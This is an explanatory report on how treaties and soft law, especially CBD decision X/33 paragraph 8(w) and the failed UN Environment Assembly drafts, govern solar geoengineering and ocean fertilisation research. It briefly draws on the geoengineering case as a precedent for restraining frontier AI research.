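# Governing climate engineering research by soft law and treaty, and what it shows about restraining frontier AI research

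## What climate engineering is and what kinds of international rule can reach it

Climate engineering, or geoengineering, is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate system to counter global warming. No government has tried it at a scale that would change the climate. Work so far has consisted of computer modelling, laboratory studies and a small number of outdoor tests. International bodies have been trying to govern the field since 2007, so most of their rules apply to research.

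Climate engineering covers two kinds of technique. Carbon dioxide removal takes the gas out of the air, which addresses the cause of warming. Solar geoengineering, which official documents usually call solar radiation modification (SRM), cools the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back to space. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* stresses that this could mask warming but not fix it, because the carbon dioxide remains in the air. *Solar Geoengineering* (Parson and Keith, 2024), a review of the field, notes that experts long treated the two as one subject and separated them only in the past decade, when carbon removal became a normal part of climate planning. The first international rules were written before that separation with a carbon removal method in mind, and some of them later came to cover solar geoengineering.

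### How the techniques would work

Ocean fertilisation adds iron to surface water to make plankton grow. Across the Southern Ocean and parts of the Pacific, surface water holds plenty of nitrogen and phosphorus but too little iron for plankton to make full use of them. Spreading dissolved iron there from a ship can set off a bloom within weeks. The plankton take up carbon dioxide as they grow, and the water then draws more of it from the air. Animals and bacteria consume most of the bloom near the surface and release the carbon again, so the climate benefits only from the part that sinks into the deep sea, where the carbon stays out of the atmosphere for a century or more. Research ships ran about a dozen small trials between 1993 and 2009. Most produced a bloom, but few measured much carbon sinking. A large programme might also strip oxygen from deep water, favour toxic plankton, or use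 up nutrients that feed fisheries elsewhere.

Stratospheric aerosol injection imitates the cooling effect of large volcanic eruptions. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by 0.2 to 0.6°C in the following year, according to Poulin (2026), *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. In the usual proposal, aircraft release sulphur dioxide at about 20 kilometres, in the stratosphere. Over about a month the gas oxidises and combines with water into fine droplets of sulphuric acid, which scatter sunlight. Rain does not wash the droplets out of the stratosphere, so they stay up for more than a year and a half, compared with a few days for the same pollution near the ground. Parson and Keith estimate that the same cooling therefore takes a hundredth of the sulphur it would take near the ground. The side effects include some ozone loss and altered rainfall, and climate models disagree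 about which regions would get wetter or drier. If a long programme ended suddenly while greenhouse gases were still high, the suppressed warming would return quickly, an effect researchers call termination shock.

Marine cloud brightening would whiten low clouds over the sea. Ships or buoys would spray a fine mist of seawater, which dries into salt crystals that drift up into the cloud. With more particles to condense on, the cloud's water forms more, smaller droplets, which reflect more light. Ship exhaust already does this by accident and leaves bright streaks called ship tracks. The result depends on local weather, and in some conditions the added salt has little effect or even makes the cloud less reflective. The spraying equipment is also far from ready. Parson and Keith estimate that a useful programme would need at least ten thousand spraying systems, each making about a thousand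 times as many particles per second as the best laboratory nozzle does now.

### What it would cost, and who could do it

Aerosol injection dominates the debate partly because it looks cheap. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by a group that researches the future of AI, puts the direct cost at 1 to 10 billion dollars a year and the global benefit at roughly 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Other cost estimates vary widely. The low end in Poulin's primer is 500 million dollars per decade, while *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a technical paper on how states might coordinate, estimates about 100 billion dollars a year for a very large programme using manufactured particles.

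Much of that spread comes from how much cooling each estimate assumes. Parson and Keith think aircraft could deliver material to 20 kilometres for a few thousand dollars a ton. *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, from SRM360, an information site on sunlight reflection, estimates about 0.1°C of cooling per million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. At 3,000 dollars a tonne, 10 billion dollars would lift a little over 3 million tonnes, enough for about 0.3°C. One degree would cost 30 billion or more, in line with the "tens of billions" that SRM360 reports. So the AI Impacts cost range covers only a modest programme, while its benefit figure counts most of the damage from climate change as avoided. Even at 100 billion dollars a year, though, the benefits would exceed the direct cost at least tenfold.

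Emissions cuts by one country do little unless others follow, but a single operator's fleet releasing aerosols into the stratosphere would change the sunlight over everybody, because winds there spread the particles around the globe. Releasing much more material in one hemisphere than the other would shift the tropical rain belt.

Fewer actors could deploy stratospheric aerosol injection than its price suggests. Cooling the planet by 1°C by mid-century would take a fleet of a hundred or more aircraft of a type that does not yet exist. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) count ten states whose aerospace industries could build such a fleet. They argue that only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. They call this conclusion provisional, and it assumes that those two powers will continue to dominate the world.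 A rich individual could do far less. SRM360 estimates that for about 30 million dollars, someone could convert a business jet and release 5 tonnes of material, roughly a millionth of what substantial cooling takes. A lone billionaire would therefore mostly be a publicity problem. The harder problem for international law is that a few capable states could make a decision that affects all the others.

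### From computer model to deployment

Research on these techniques can be divided into stages of increasing scale. The first is computer modelling, on which one international comparison project, running since 2011, has produced 170 papers. Next comes laboratory work, such as measuring chemical reaction rates or testing spray nozzles, and then small outdoor tests, such as one planned by Harvard researchers to release chalk dust from a balloon and watch how it dispersed. The next stage would be a test large enough to produce a measurable response in the climate, and the last would be deployment, the use of the technique for its purpose.

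The early stages of research matter to rule-makers because the later ones depend on them. Until 2006 scientists largely avoided publishing on climate engineering, and one or two papers appeared a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published an essay in favour of research, and by 2009 the count had passed fifty. According to AI Impacts, large countries are unwilling to deploy climate engineering without outdoor experiments that measure its effects and risks, so blocking the experiments also blocks deployment.

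A large test is hard to tell apart from a deployment because the climate is noisy. Global temperature naturally varies by around a tenth of a degree from one year to the next, so researchers would have to sustain a deliberate cooling of that size for many years to detect it. According to SRM360, achieving 0.1°C of cooling by operating only over the Arctic would take at least a decade of preparation, then about 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from converted airliners, at a cost of billions a year. Such an experiment would alter real weather for as long as it ran. An outside inspector would see the same aircraft and the same sulphur in a test as in a deployment, and only the operator's stated purpose would differ.

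Some opponents extend the argument to research, holding that none of it is clearly separable from deployment or that it builds momentum towards use. Small tests are physically distinct from deployment, since the field experiments proposed so far are, as Parson and Keith point out, millions to billions of times too small to affect the climate discernibly. But a tiny test could still build support for a bigger one, and measuring the sulphur released cannot settle whether it does.

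### Which legal instruments bind whom

A treaty binds only the states that have formally accepted it, which are called its parties. Signing is normally not enough. A government must then ratify the treaty by completing its own approval procedure, often a vote in the legislature, and depositing a formal acceptance. Almost every state is a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), but the United States signed it in 1993 and never ratified it. The United States did ratify the 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea, but not the stricter 1996 London Protocol meant to replace it. The United States, one of the two states that could deploy aerosols alone, is therefore not a party to two of the main treaties.

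A binding treaty restrains only the conduct it prohibits. The 1976 convention on environmental modification clearly covers climate engineering techniques, but it prohibits only their military or other hostile use.

An amendment changes a treaty's text, and states have to ratify it like a treaty. Adopting an amendment at a meeting creates no obligation. It enters into force when enough parties have accepted it, which for the London Protocol means two-thirds of them. It then binds only the parties that accept it.

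Conference decisions are much quicker. The parties to a treaty meet every year or two and adopt texts on how to carry it out. The October 2026 meeting of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) in Yerevan produced nearly fifty, according to the convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Such decisions are soft law, meaning they do not bind states as treaties do, unless the treaty gives them legal force. The CBD's parties work by consensus, so a text passes when no party present objects. This gives each party something close to a veto, and negotiators tend to win over the last objector with weaker verbs and more exceptions.

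Resolutions carry similar weight. The UN Environment Assembly acts through them, and because all UN members belong to it, it doesn't have the problem of non-parties. The London bodies also pass resolutions, and these can have slightly more legal effect than most soft law. When the parties agree on how to read a treaty, a court may take that agreement into account when interpreting the treaty.

Customary law, the body of rules that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as law, binds even states that have ratified no treaty. It requires a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause significant damage to other states or to areas beyond any state's territory. Arbitrators applied an early version of this duty in 1941 to a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farms in the United States. A state that takes reasonable care does not breach the duty even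 if damage occurs, and the injured state has to show what caused the damage. A small balloon test would cause too little damage to justify a claim. After a deployment, a state whose monsoon failed would have to prove that the aerosols were the cause and not ordinary variation, which would be difficult because models cannot project regional rainfall precisely. Parson and Keith add that customary principles do not account for a technology that would lower some climate risks while creating new ones.

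### Main events, 2007 to 2026

- **2007:** Planktos, a US company, planned to spread iron in the Pacific near the Galápagos, and scientific advisers to the London treaties issued a statement of concern.
- **May 2008:** The CBD conference asked governments to hold back ocean fertilisation, apart from small studies in coastal waters.
- **October 2008:** The London parties resolved that only legitimate scientific research on ocean fertilisation should go ahead.
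- **2009:** The German-Indian LOHAFEX expedition fertilised a patch of the Southern Ocean after the German government had first halted it.
- **October 2010:** The London parties adopted a framework for assessing ocean fertilisation experiments.
- **October 2010:** The CBD conference adopted a broader text on all climate-related geoengineering.
- **2012:** The British SPICE project cancelled a test of a balloon and hose for lifting particles.
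- **2012:** A company backed by a Haida village spread about 100 tonnes of iron compound off western Canada.
- **October 2013:** Parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, which is not in force.
- **2015:** Harvard researchers began SCoPEx, the chalk-dust experiment.
- **2019:** The UN Environment Assembly failed to adopt a resolution on geoengineering.
- **2021:** The SCoPEx team dropped a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups objected.
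- **2022:** A group of scholars called for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering.
- **2022:** Make Sunsets, a US start-up, launched sulphur dioxide balloons in Mexico.
- **2023:** Mexico announced that it would ban solar geoengineering.
- **2024:** A second resolution failed at the UN Environment Assembly.
- **2024:** Harvard ended SCoPEx.
- **2024:** The city council of Alameda, California, halted a cloud brightening test.
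- **2024:** Tennessee banned deployment, and Florida followed in 2025.
- **2025:** ARIA, a British government research agency, committed 57 million pounds to the field, including a few small outdoor experiments.
- **October 2025:** Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli start-up, announced 60 million dollars in funding for aerosol work.
- **October 2026:** More than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met in Reykjavik for a summit that Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described as the field beginning to emerge from the shadows.

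### Why people concerned with AI study this case

Frontier AI research is work to build AI systems more capable than any existing ones. People who want to restrain it look for valuable technologies that capable states have left alone, and geoengineering is a leading candidate. AI Impacts wrote its case study for a collection of such "resisted technological temptations" because, if they exist, human-level AI could be feasible and still stay unbuilt. According to the study, both fields offer benefits far larger than their direct cost, allow a single actor to cause global consequences, and have unclear governance. The study concludes that preventing research can prevent implementation. But it attributes the prevention to campaigns against particular experiments and to the opposition of most climate scientists, which left little funding. Treaties and resolutions play little part in its explanation.

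## Deciding whether to forbid research or supervise it, and in which forum

If blocking experiments also blocks deployment, as AI Impacts argues, then opponents of deployment have a reason to forbid experiments too. But without experiments, nobody learns whether the technique would have worked or whom it would have harmed. The three competing proposals for solar geoengineering are a ban on developing and using it, a moratorium on deployment that leaves research unrestricted, and public research under international supervision.

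### A ban on development and use

The best-known proposal for a ban is *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement* (Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, 2022). Governments that joined would stop funding the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments on their territory, refuse patents and promise not to deploy what others develop. They would also object whenever an international institution treated solar geoengineering as a policy option, including in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Ordinary atmospheric research would remain unrestricted. Regulators would distinguish it from geoengineering research mostly by the purpose researchers state in proposals and funding requests. The proposal leaves open whether the agreement would be permanent.

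The case for a ban is mainly political. Someone would have to decide how much to cool the planet, where to release the particles, for how long, and who pays for any harm. Each choice moves risk from one region to another, so Biermann and colleagues think fair control would require giving the most vulnerable countries a collective veto over technology that rich countries own. They find no existing institution that could provide one. The UN General Assembly cannot enforce its decisions, the Security Council cannot act against its five permanent members, and the United States and Russia would be unlikely to accept one vote per country. Biermann and colleagues conclude that the present international system cannot govern deployment. They also fear that the prospect of a cheap fix would give energy companies an argument for delaying emissions cuts.

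A coalition of willing governments could start the agreement without the great powers by declaring its opposition to solar geoengineering. Biermann and colleagues expect that funders, foundations and universities would then back away from the technology, including in countries that had not joined. By January 2026, more than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed the call, according to the campaign's own *Who opposes solar geoengineering*.

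Some treaties restrict research. The clearest examples in Gupta, Biermann and colleagues (2024), *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering*, are the ban on research aimed at producing chemical weapons and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which covers peaceful as well as military tests. They also cite the 1997 landmines treaty, which small states and campaigners pushed through against American opposition, and argue that it still changed American behaviour abroad.

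These precedents are weaker than they look. The test ban opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the landmines treaty, citing the threat from Russia. All three treaties also deal with weapons that had already killed people, whereas solar geoengineering has so far harmed nobody and its advocates expect it to save lives.

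Even supporters disagree about how much research the agreement would stop. Duncan McLaren, a climate policy researcher, signed it and explained why in *Should There Be a 'Non-Use' Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* (2023). He reads it as compatible with well-governed research and would prefer a moratorium to a permanent ban. A reader replied that no climate scientist would invest time in work that public money could not develop and the IPCC could not assess. McLaren conceded that the line between research and development is unclear. A drafter would have to settle that point first, because it determines whether the agreement bans a technology or a field of study.

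### A moratorium on deployment, with research allowed

Governments could instead suspend large-scale use and let research continue. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent high-level panel on the risk of missing the Paris climate targets, recommended a moratorium on large interventions together with more research and talks on governance. Parson and Keith defend the call for research. They accept that the fear of a slide towards deployment may have some basis, but say it calls for careful management and continued watchfulness, not for blocking the work.

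A moratorium on deployment is attractive because it separates deployment, which nearly everyone opposes for now, from research, which people dispute. Governments would give up little by agreeing to it, since nobody with the means to deploy proposes to do so soon, and it might make research easier to accept. Parson and Keith warn that refusing to discuss the technology except to reject it has probably raised the danger of uninformed or hasty use. If that refusal continued, a government facing a climate emergency in twenty years could still deploy the technology but would know less about it.

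It is hard to draw a line between a large test and a deployment because they look alike from outside. A limit on the quantity of material released would be easier to check than a limit on the purpose of the release, but it would not address the slow build-up of firms, patents and expertise that worries supporters of non-use.

### Supervised public research

The most official statement of the third position is *Solar Radiation Modification*, a working paper that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published in May 2026. UNEP found that current science does not support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change. It still left room for "a limited scientific inquiry" under transparent and globally coordinated oversight, with a larger role for the countries most exposed to climate harm.

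How the research is funded is one reason to want public supervision. In a 2025 issues note, also titled *Solar Radiation Modification*, UNEP reported that funding had grown from about 35 million dollars in 2010–2014 to over 110 million in 2020–2024. Institutions in high-income countries held more than 98 per cent of it. UNEP expected annual support to reach 40 to 55 million dollars, nearly half of it private. Research will therefore probably continue whatever UN bodies recommend, and an international ban that only some governments accepted could leave more of it to private companies.

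Both supporters and opponents of research criticised UNEP's working paper. SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* (2026) collected replies from people who favour research. Kwesi Quagraine, a Ghanaian climate scientist, objected that "not enough evidence to deploy" and "not viable" are different findings, and that the second could lead African scientists to lose their funding while research in rich countries continued. Josh Horton, who works on geoengineering policy at the University of Chicago, noted that UNEP had faulted the technology for not addressing the cause of warming, which adaptation doesn't do either. Supporters of non-use argued in *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), a response on their campaign's site, that UNEP had listed problems that research cannot solve, such as who would control the planet's temperature, and then recommended research. They added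 that being consulted gives an exposed country no power to refuse.

UNEP's position is weakest on practical grounds because it depends on globally coordinated oversight. UNEP's own 2025 note records that no agreed international norms or institutions exist to govern this research. Without them, a policy of supervising research comes close to leaving it alone.

### Does precaution forbid experiments meant to reduce uncertainty?

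All three camps appeal to the precautionary principle. The usual version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The camps disagree about which threat is meant. People who most fear warming can read the principle as a reason to study every possible remedy, while people who fear the remedy read it as a reason to hold back.

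In November 2026, a group of legal, social and natural scientists led by the law scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh published the fullest version of the second reading. The University of Amsterdam's announcement, *Precaution means non-use*, explains their reasoning. Precaution ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. For solar geoengineering, only a programme large enough to change the climate could supply that evidence, and it would impose the risks under study. The restraint therefore stays, because the evidence can never be gathered safely. The group concludes that states should not allow development, outdoor experiments or deployment.

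Parson and Keith had already answered an argument of this kind. They wrote that if opponents presume that investigating a harm sets it off, no finding could ever count against the opponents' view. They compare this reasoning to a shift in the legal burden of proof, which evidence alone cannot refute. The non-use group accepts that description and defends the shift. Its 2026 response to UNEP cites three recent advisory opinions. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the International Court of Justice tied precaution to the care that states owe the environment, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. These opinions support the group's position, but they are not binding, and they concern states' duties in the face of climate change. The group itself extends their reasoning to the release of a few kilograms of chalk.

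Small tests can reduce only some of the uncertainty. Parson and Keith report that nobody knows whether solid particles would disperse in the stratosphere or quickly clump together, and a small plume from a balloon could help to show that. But it could not show the effects on a monsoon or the ecosystems that depend on it. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist in the non-use group, says that only full-scale deployment could. UNEP concedes much of this in the working paper, describing field experiments as "inherently limited in scope". Small tests can therefore rule out a version of the idea at almost no risk to anyone, as they would if the particles clumped. They cannot show that a technique is safe, because the questions about rainfall would remain even if the particles dispersed well.

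Even so, Cramer's claim is a little too strong. Large volcanic eruptions show how the whole climate responds without any deployment, although a single pulse that fades in a few years is an imperfect guide to decades of continuous release. Deployment that started at a low level and increased slowly would also impose only a fraction of the risk, at least at first. But it would still alter everyone's weather, and the non-use group has a fair point that nobody has a mandate to start that.

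The precautionary principle applies to small tests only if they make deployment more likely, because the releases themselves are far too small to cause serious harm. Whether tests do this is a political question that courts have not settled. UNEP, in a passage that the non-use group quotes against it, warns that research momentum and funding can narrow later choices. But two decades of serious research have brought no government close to deploying, and public opposition has stopped several tiny experiments, which would be surprising if small tests led easily to deployment. Companies with investors eventually need customers, so the growing share of private money is a better reason to worry.

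The non-use group's account of precaution also fits poorly with its conclusion. The account includes a second stage in which decision-makers weigh the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Yet the group refuses to weigh the dangers of warming against those of solar geoengineering, because it sees warming as an argument for cutting emissions. That answer depends on those cuts being made. The UN climate conference in Antalya closed in November 2026 without agreeing its main decision, and the draft acknowledged that warming would probably pass 1.5°C within a few years. Aarti Gupta, a member of the group, argues instead that the failure at Antalya makes it more urgent to stop governments from using overshoot as an excuse. Much of the disagreement is about whether research into solar geoengineering weakens emissions cuts, and neither side has shown whether it does.

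### Comparing the forums

Whichever rule a government prefers, it has to take it somewhere.

| Forum | Members | What it can reach | Legal force | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Convention (1972) | Nearly 90 states | Dumping at sea, and ocean fertilisation through resolutions | Treaty binds; resolutions do not | Party |
| London Protocol (1996) | Just over 50 states | The same, and other marine geoengineering if its amendment enters into force | Treaty binds; resolutions do not | Not a party |
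| Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) | 196 parties | Any geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Decisions on geoengineering do not bind | Signed, never ratified |
| UN Environment Assembly | All 193 UN members | Any environmental question | Resolutions do not bind | Member |
| UN climate convention | 198 parties | Greenhouse gases and their effects; no rule on reflecting sunlight | Treaty binds; most decisions do not | Party; ordered its own withdrawal in January 2026 |
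| Environmental modification convention, ENMOD (1976) | Nearly 80 states | Military or other hostile use only | Treaty binds | Party |

No forum in the table combines American membership, a remit that covers solar geoengineering research and the power to make binding rules. The London bodies have the strongest law and the most experience of judging experiments, but they cover only the sea. The CBD's members have adopted the broadest text on geoengineering, but the United States is not a member. ENMOD fits worst. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, but the states most likely to deploy geoengineering hold vetoes there. Parson and Keith note that ENMOD's clause on peaceful cooperation could even support an international research programme.

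The UN climate convention is an obvious forum to consider, and India suggested in 2024 that any expert work should feed into its scientific advisory body. But the convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, which reflecting sunlight does not do. Its members also decide by consensus and already struggle to agree on emissions. The remaining option is the Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, which usually meets every two years in Nairobi. It can take up any environmental issue, but its resolutions are only soft law.

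### The failed drafts of 2019 and 2024

Switzerland brought a proposal on geoengineering to the UN Environment Assembly in March 2019, backed by ten other states, including Mexico, Senegal and South Korea. They asked UNEP to assess both carbon removal and solar methods, covering the scientific evidence and possible means of governance, according to *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution* from Harvard's Salata Institute. *Scientific American* reported that the sponsors hoped to make the Assembly the UN's main forum for the issue.

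The United States and Saudi Arabia objected to Switzerland's draft resolution. They wanted to leave any assessment to the IPCC, and American negotiators refused to accept another study before the IPCC's next report, due in 2021 and 2022. They also wanted carbon removal and solar geoengineering handled separately. The European Union and Bolivia pressed for precautionary language, which the Americans resisted. Switzerland offered a shorter draft that met many of the objectors' demands, but withdrew it when they still objected. UNEP commissioned an expert report anyway, without the authority of a resolution.

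Opposition hardened between the two attempts. In August 2023 the African Ministerial Conference on the Environment called for a "global governance mechanism for non-use of solar radiation management". The call was not binding and did not create the mechanism, but it gave 54 African countries an agreed position to bring to Nairobi. The European Parliament called for a non-use agreement that December.

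Switzerland returned that same month with a narrower draft resolution, co-sponsored by Monaco. It dropped carbon removal and asked for an expert group on solar geoengineering, for which UNEP would write a report. The report was to cover definitions, the state of the science, who was doing what, the risks and benefits of each technique, ethical questions, and recommendations for further work (Chatterjee 2024, *Solar Radiation Modification resolution withdrawn at UNEA-6*). Guinea and Senegal had also co-sponsored the resolution but withdrew their support during the preparatory talks.

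Negotiators then fought over almost every part of it:

- **What to assess.** The United States, Saudi Arabia, Japan and India wanted a scientific study of risks and benefits. The African Group and the European Union wanted the focus on risks, along with ethics, human rights and security. Pakistan asked the drafters to replace "potential risks" with "unacceptable risks" throughout.
- **Who should do it.** The United States preferred the World Climate Research Programme, a network of climate scientists linked to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). African states wanted UNEP, which they trusted to look beyond climate models.
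- **What to recall in the preamble.** The African Group wanted a reference to its ministers' call for non-use, and Mexico wanted one to the CBD's 2010 decision. Mexico also wanted to condemn experiments done without a state's consent, after Make Sunsets' balloon launches on its territory. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed any mention of non-use or of moratoriums.

Duncan McLaren and Olaf Corry, a professor of global security, watched the talks and described how they ended in *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* (2024). Successive drafts proposed less, until the expert group was dropped. Under the last compromise, UNEP would only have written a paper on options for a repository of existing information, to be set up with the WMO. The African states could not accept the WMO's role in it, or wording that seemed to approve unspecified new "activities".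 The United States opposed collecting the views of governments and interest groups before the scientific information had been gathered. It also found the preamble too strong on precaution, while the African states, Pakistan, Mexico and the Pacific islands found it too weak. Switzerland withdrew the text on 29 February 2024.

The United States and the members of the African Group both preferred no resolution to the draft under discussion, and under consensus either preference was enough to block it. The African Group did not oppose adopting a resolution as such, according to the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, in *A Controversial SRM Resolution Was Withdrawn at UNEA-6* (2024). McLaren and Corry's follow-up post leans towards blaming the United States alone. They suspect that Washington wanted to keep its freedom of action in a technology where it leads. McLaren had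 signed the non-use call, so this is not a neutral reading, and the American questions were reasonable: governance by whom, of which technology, and what counts as use?

Switzerland tried twice to start with the least controversial step, gathering information, and failed both times. Delegates saw that whichever body gathered the information would also decide which kinds of knowledge counted, and that an official study could make the technology look like a normal option. A sponsor who begins with a neutral expert report can expect governments to negotiate it as if it were the rule itself.

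The UN Environment Assembly adopted no resolution on solar geoengineering at its next session, in December 2025. UNEP issued its working paper five months later under its general mandate to keep the environment under review. Biermann and Gupta (2024) suggest in *A paradigm shift?* that supporters of non-use should turn to the UN General Assembly, where developing countries hold a majority of the votes. A majority there could adopt the language that failed in Nairobi for lack of consensus, but it could not oblige the United States or China to follow the resolution.

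## Writing a moratorium in soft law: the Convention on Biological Diversity

In October 2010, fourteen years before the second Nairobi draft collapsed, the parties to the CBD met at Nagoya, Japan, and adopted a text on climate engineering by consensus. It sounds stricter than anything Switzerland proposed in Nairobi, and the parties have reaffirmed it three times. Campaigners call it a moratorium on the whole field, while others who follow the talks describe it as advice against large-scale use, and its wording allows either reading.

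### The 2008 decision on ocean fertilisation

The Nagoya text grew out of a narrower one, decision IX/16 C, which the parties adopted in May 2008, a year after the Planktos affair began. They requested one another, and urged governments outside the convention, to ensure that no ocean fertilisation took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, including an assessment of the risks, and a global, transparent and effective system of control. ETC Group (2024), a campaign organisation that tracks new technologies, calls the decision "groundbreaking" and stresses that all the parties agreed to it.

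The parties made an exception for small-scale scientific studies in coastal waters. Such a study had to meet a need for specific data, be thoroughly assessed beforehand and be strictly controlled. Nobody could use it to sell carbon offsets or for any other commercial purpose, which ruled out the kind of business Planktos had planned.

The coastal limit was a poor choice. Rivers, dust and seabed sediments already supply most coastal water with iron, so adding more there usually proves little. Read literally, the exception allowed research only in these waters, which are also close to people's fishing grounds. One advantage of a limit based on place is that an inspector can check a ship's position. But the law of the sea does not define "coastal waters", and the LOHAFEX expedition soon led to a dispute over what the phrase meant.

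### Paragraph 8(w), phrase by phrase

The 2010 text is paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33, a long decision on biodiversity and climate change. The convention's web page *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reprints the paragraph, a single sentence of roughly 140 words.

People who quote that sentence tend to start at its first word, "Ensure", and leave out the verb that governs it. The sentence is the twenty-third item in a list, which the conference introduces when it "invites Parties and other Governments, according to national circumstances and priorities" to "consider the guidance below". The 2008 wording was stronger, because in it the parties requested one another to stop an activity. Under the 2010 wording, a government could read the guidance, weigh it against its own priorities, approve a large experiment and still have done everything it was invited to do.

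Under the decision, governments should ensure that no "climate-related geo-engineering activities" that may affect biodiversity take place. A footnote gives a working definition of geo-engineering as any technology that deliberately reduces the sunlight reaching the surface, or increases the storage of carbon from the atmosphere, on a large scale that may affect biodiversity. The drafters excluded the capture of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air, and they intended the definition to serve only until a more precise one was developed.

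The footnote almost certainly covers more than its drafters wanted. It includes a national tree-planting programme, which stores carbon from the air on a large scale and certainly affects biodiversity. The footnote also leaves out at least one proposal, thinning high ice clouds so that more heat escapes to space, because that would neither dim the sun nor store carbon.

The conditions for ending the pause changed too. In 2008 the pause was to last until the science was adequate and a control system existed. Under the 2010 text, "in the absence of" a global control system, no activity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis and "appropriate consideration" of the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. Taken literally, a control system would now be enough to end the pause, and so would adequate science and consideration of the risks, even without a control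 system.

The negotiators probably did not intend this. They also wrote that governments should act "in line and consistent with" the 2008 decision, so a lawyer could argue that both conditions still hold. But the parties named nobody to decide when the science has become "adequate", and they did not plan to build the control system themselves. In the same decision they asked the convention's secretariat to study gaps in existing mechanisms, "bearing in mind that such mechanisms may not be best placed under" the CBD. The pause therefore depends on an institution that the parties expected others to create, and both Swiss attempts to take a first step towards one at the UN Environment Assembly failed.

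The text ends with an exception for "small scale scientific research studies" in "a controlled setting", in accordance with Article 3 of the convention. That article recognises each state's right to use its own resources under its own environmental policies, and restates the customary duty to prevent damage beyond its borders. As in 2008, a study must serve a need for specific data and undergo a thorough prior assessment.

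The drafters dropped the coastal limit, which would have made no sense for work in the atmosphere. They also dropped the ban on commercial purposes, so a company whose test qualified as a scientific study could use the exception. That matters more now that companies such as Stardust Solutions raise tens of millions of dollars for aerosol work. Ocean fertilisation stays under the stricter 2008 terms, because the next item, 8(x), refers governments back to them.

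### Why people call it "de facto", and what a conference decision weighs

The word "moratorium" does not occur in paragraph 8(w). Third World Network's *De facto moratorium on geoengineering adopted by CBD Parties* (2010) carried an ETC Group dispatch, written three days after the adoption, that announced a de facto moratorium on "geoengineering projects and experiments", and the label remained in use. Lawyers who use it mean that the paragraph, like a moratorium, sets out a stop with conditions for starting again, but that no state has a legal duty to stop. The paragraph therefore works as a moratorium only as long as governments follow it.

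The convention gives its conference no general power to bind states by decision. But in its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, the International Court of Justice accepted that non-binding resolutions may help to interpret a treaty if the members adopt them by consensus or unanimously. The CBD's parties adopted 8(w) by consensus, so it meets that condition.

It is less clear which provision 8(w) would interpret, but the most likely is Article 14, which 8(w) mentions and which binds the parties. Article 14 requires them, as far as possible and as appropriate, to assess in advance any project likely to do significant harm to biodiversity. A party that allowed a large aerosol programme without an assessment would probably break Article 14 even if 8(w) did not exist. Paragraph 8(w) would help mainly as evidence that the parties already regarded geoengineering as a dangerous activity.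 It would do little against a tiny test, which is unlikely to do significant harm.

The convention's secretariat does not treat paragraph 8(w) as an instruction either. In its annotated online version of the 2012 decision, *Climate-related geoengineering*, it labels each paragraph by type, and it labels the parties' reaffirmation of 8(w) "Informational". The only paragraph it labels "Operational" for the parties as a whole invites them to fill gaps in knowledge and report on what they have done.

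The United States attends these meetings as an observer because it never ratified the convention. It cannot block a decision there, as it helped to do in Nairobi, and this probably made agreement easier. But the guidance covers the United States only as one of the "other Governments" it invites to act. Of the two states that Horton and colleagues think could deploy aerosols against strong opposition, China is a party and has accepted the guidance, while the United States has not. A government that belongs to the convention may still apply the guidance to American companies working in its territory.

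### A two-kilogram release

Suppose a university team in a country that belongs to the convention wants to release two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon at 20 kilometres and measure how the plume spreads. The Harvard SCoPEx team considered a release of about this size. The same mass of sulphur dioxide would produce a fifth of a billionth of a degree of cooling, according to SRM360's ratio. Each phrase of 8(w) can be read in two ways when applied to this test.

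| Phrase | Reading that lets the test go ahead | Reading that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Invites governments to "consider" | The government considered the guidance and then decided | The parties keep reaffirming the guidance, and in 2024 they urged one another to implement it |
| "geo-engineering activities" | Two kilograms is not "large scale", so this is not geoengineering | The definition covers technologies, and this one is meant for large-scale use |
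| "may affect biodiversity" | No organism will notice two kilograms of chalk | "May" sets a low bar, and the full technique could affect every ecosystem |
| "small scale" | Hardly any outdoor test could be smaller | The text gives no figure, so the next team will call two tonnes small |
| "controlled setting" | The team controls the dose, place and time, and tracks the plume | Only a laboratory is controlled, and nobody can call dust back from the stratosphere |
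| Article 3 | The dust harms nobody, at home or abroad | The plume will drift over countries that did not agree to it |
| "specific scientific data" | Nobody knows whether the particles will disperse or clump | The data have no use except to prepare deployment |
| "thorough prior assessment" | A short study is thorough enough for harmless dust | The assessment should cover what the test leads to |

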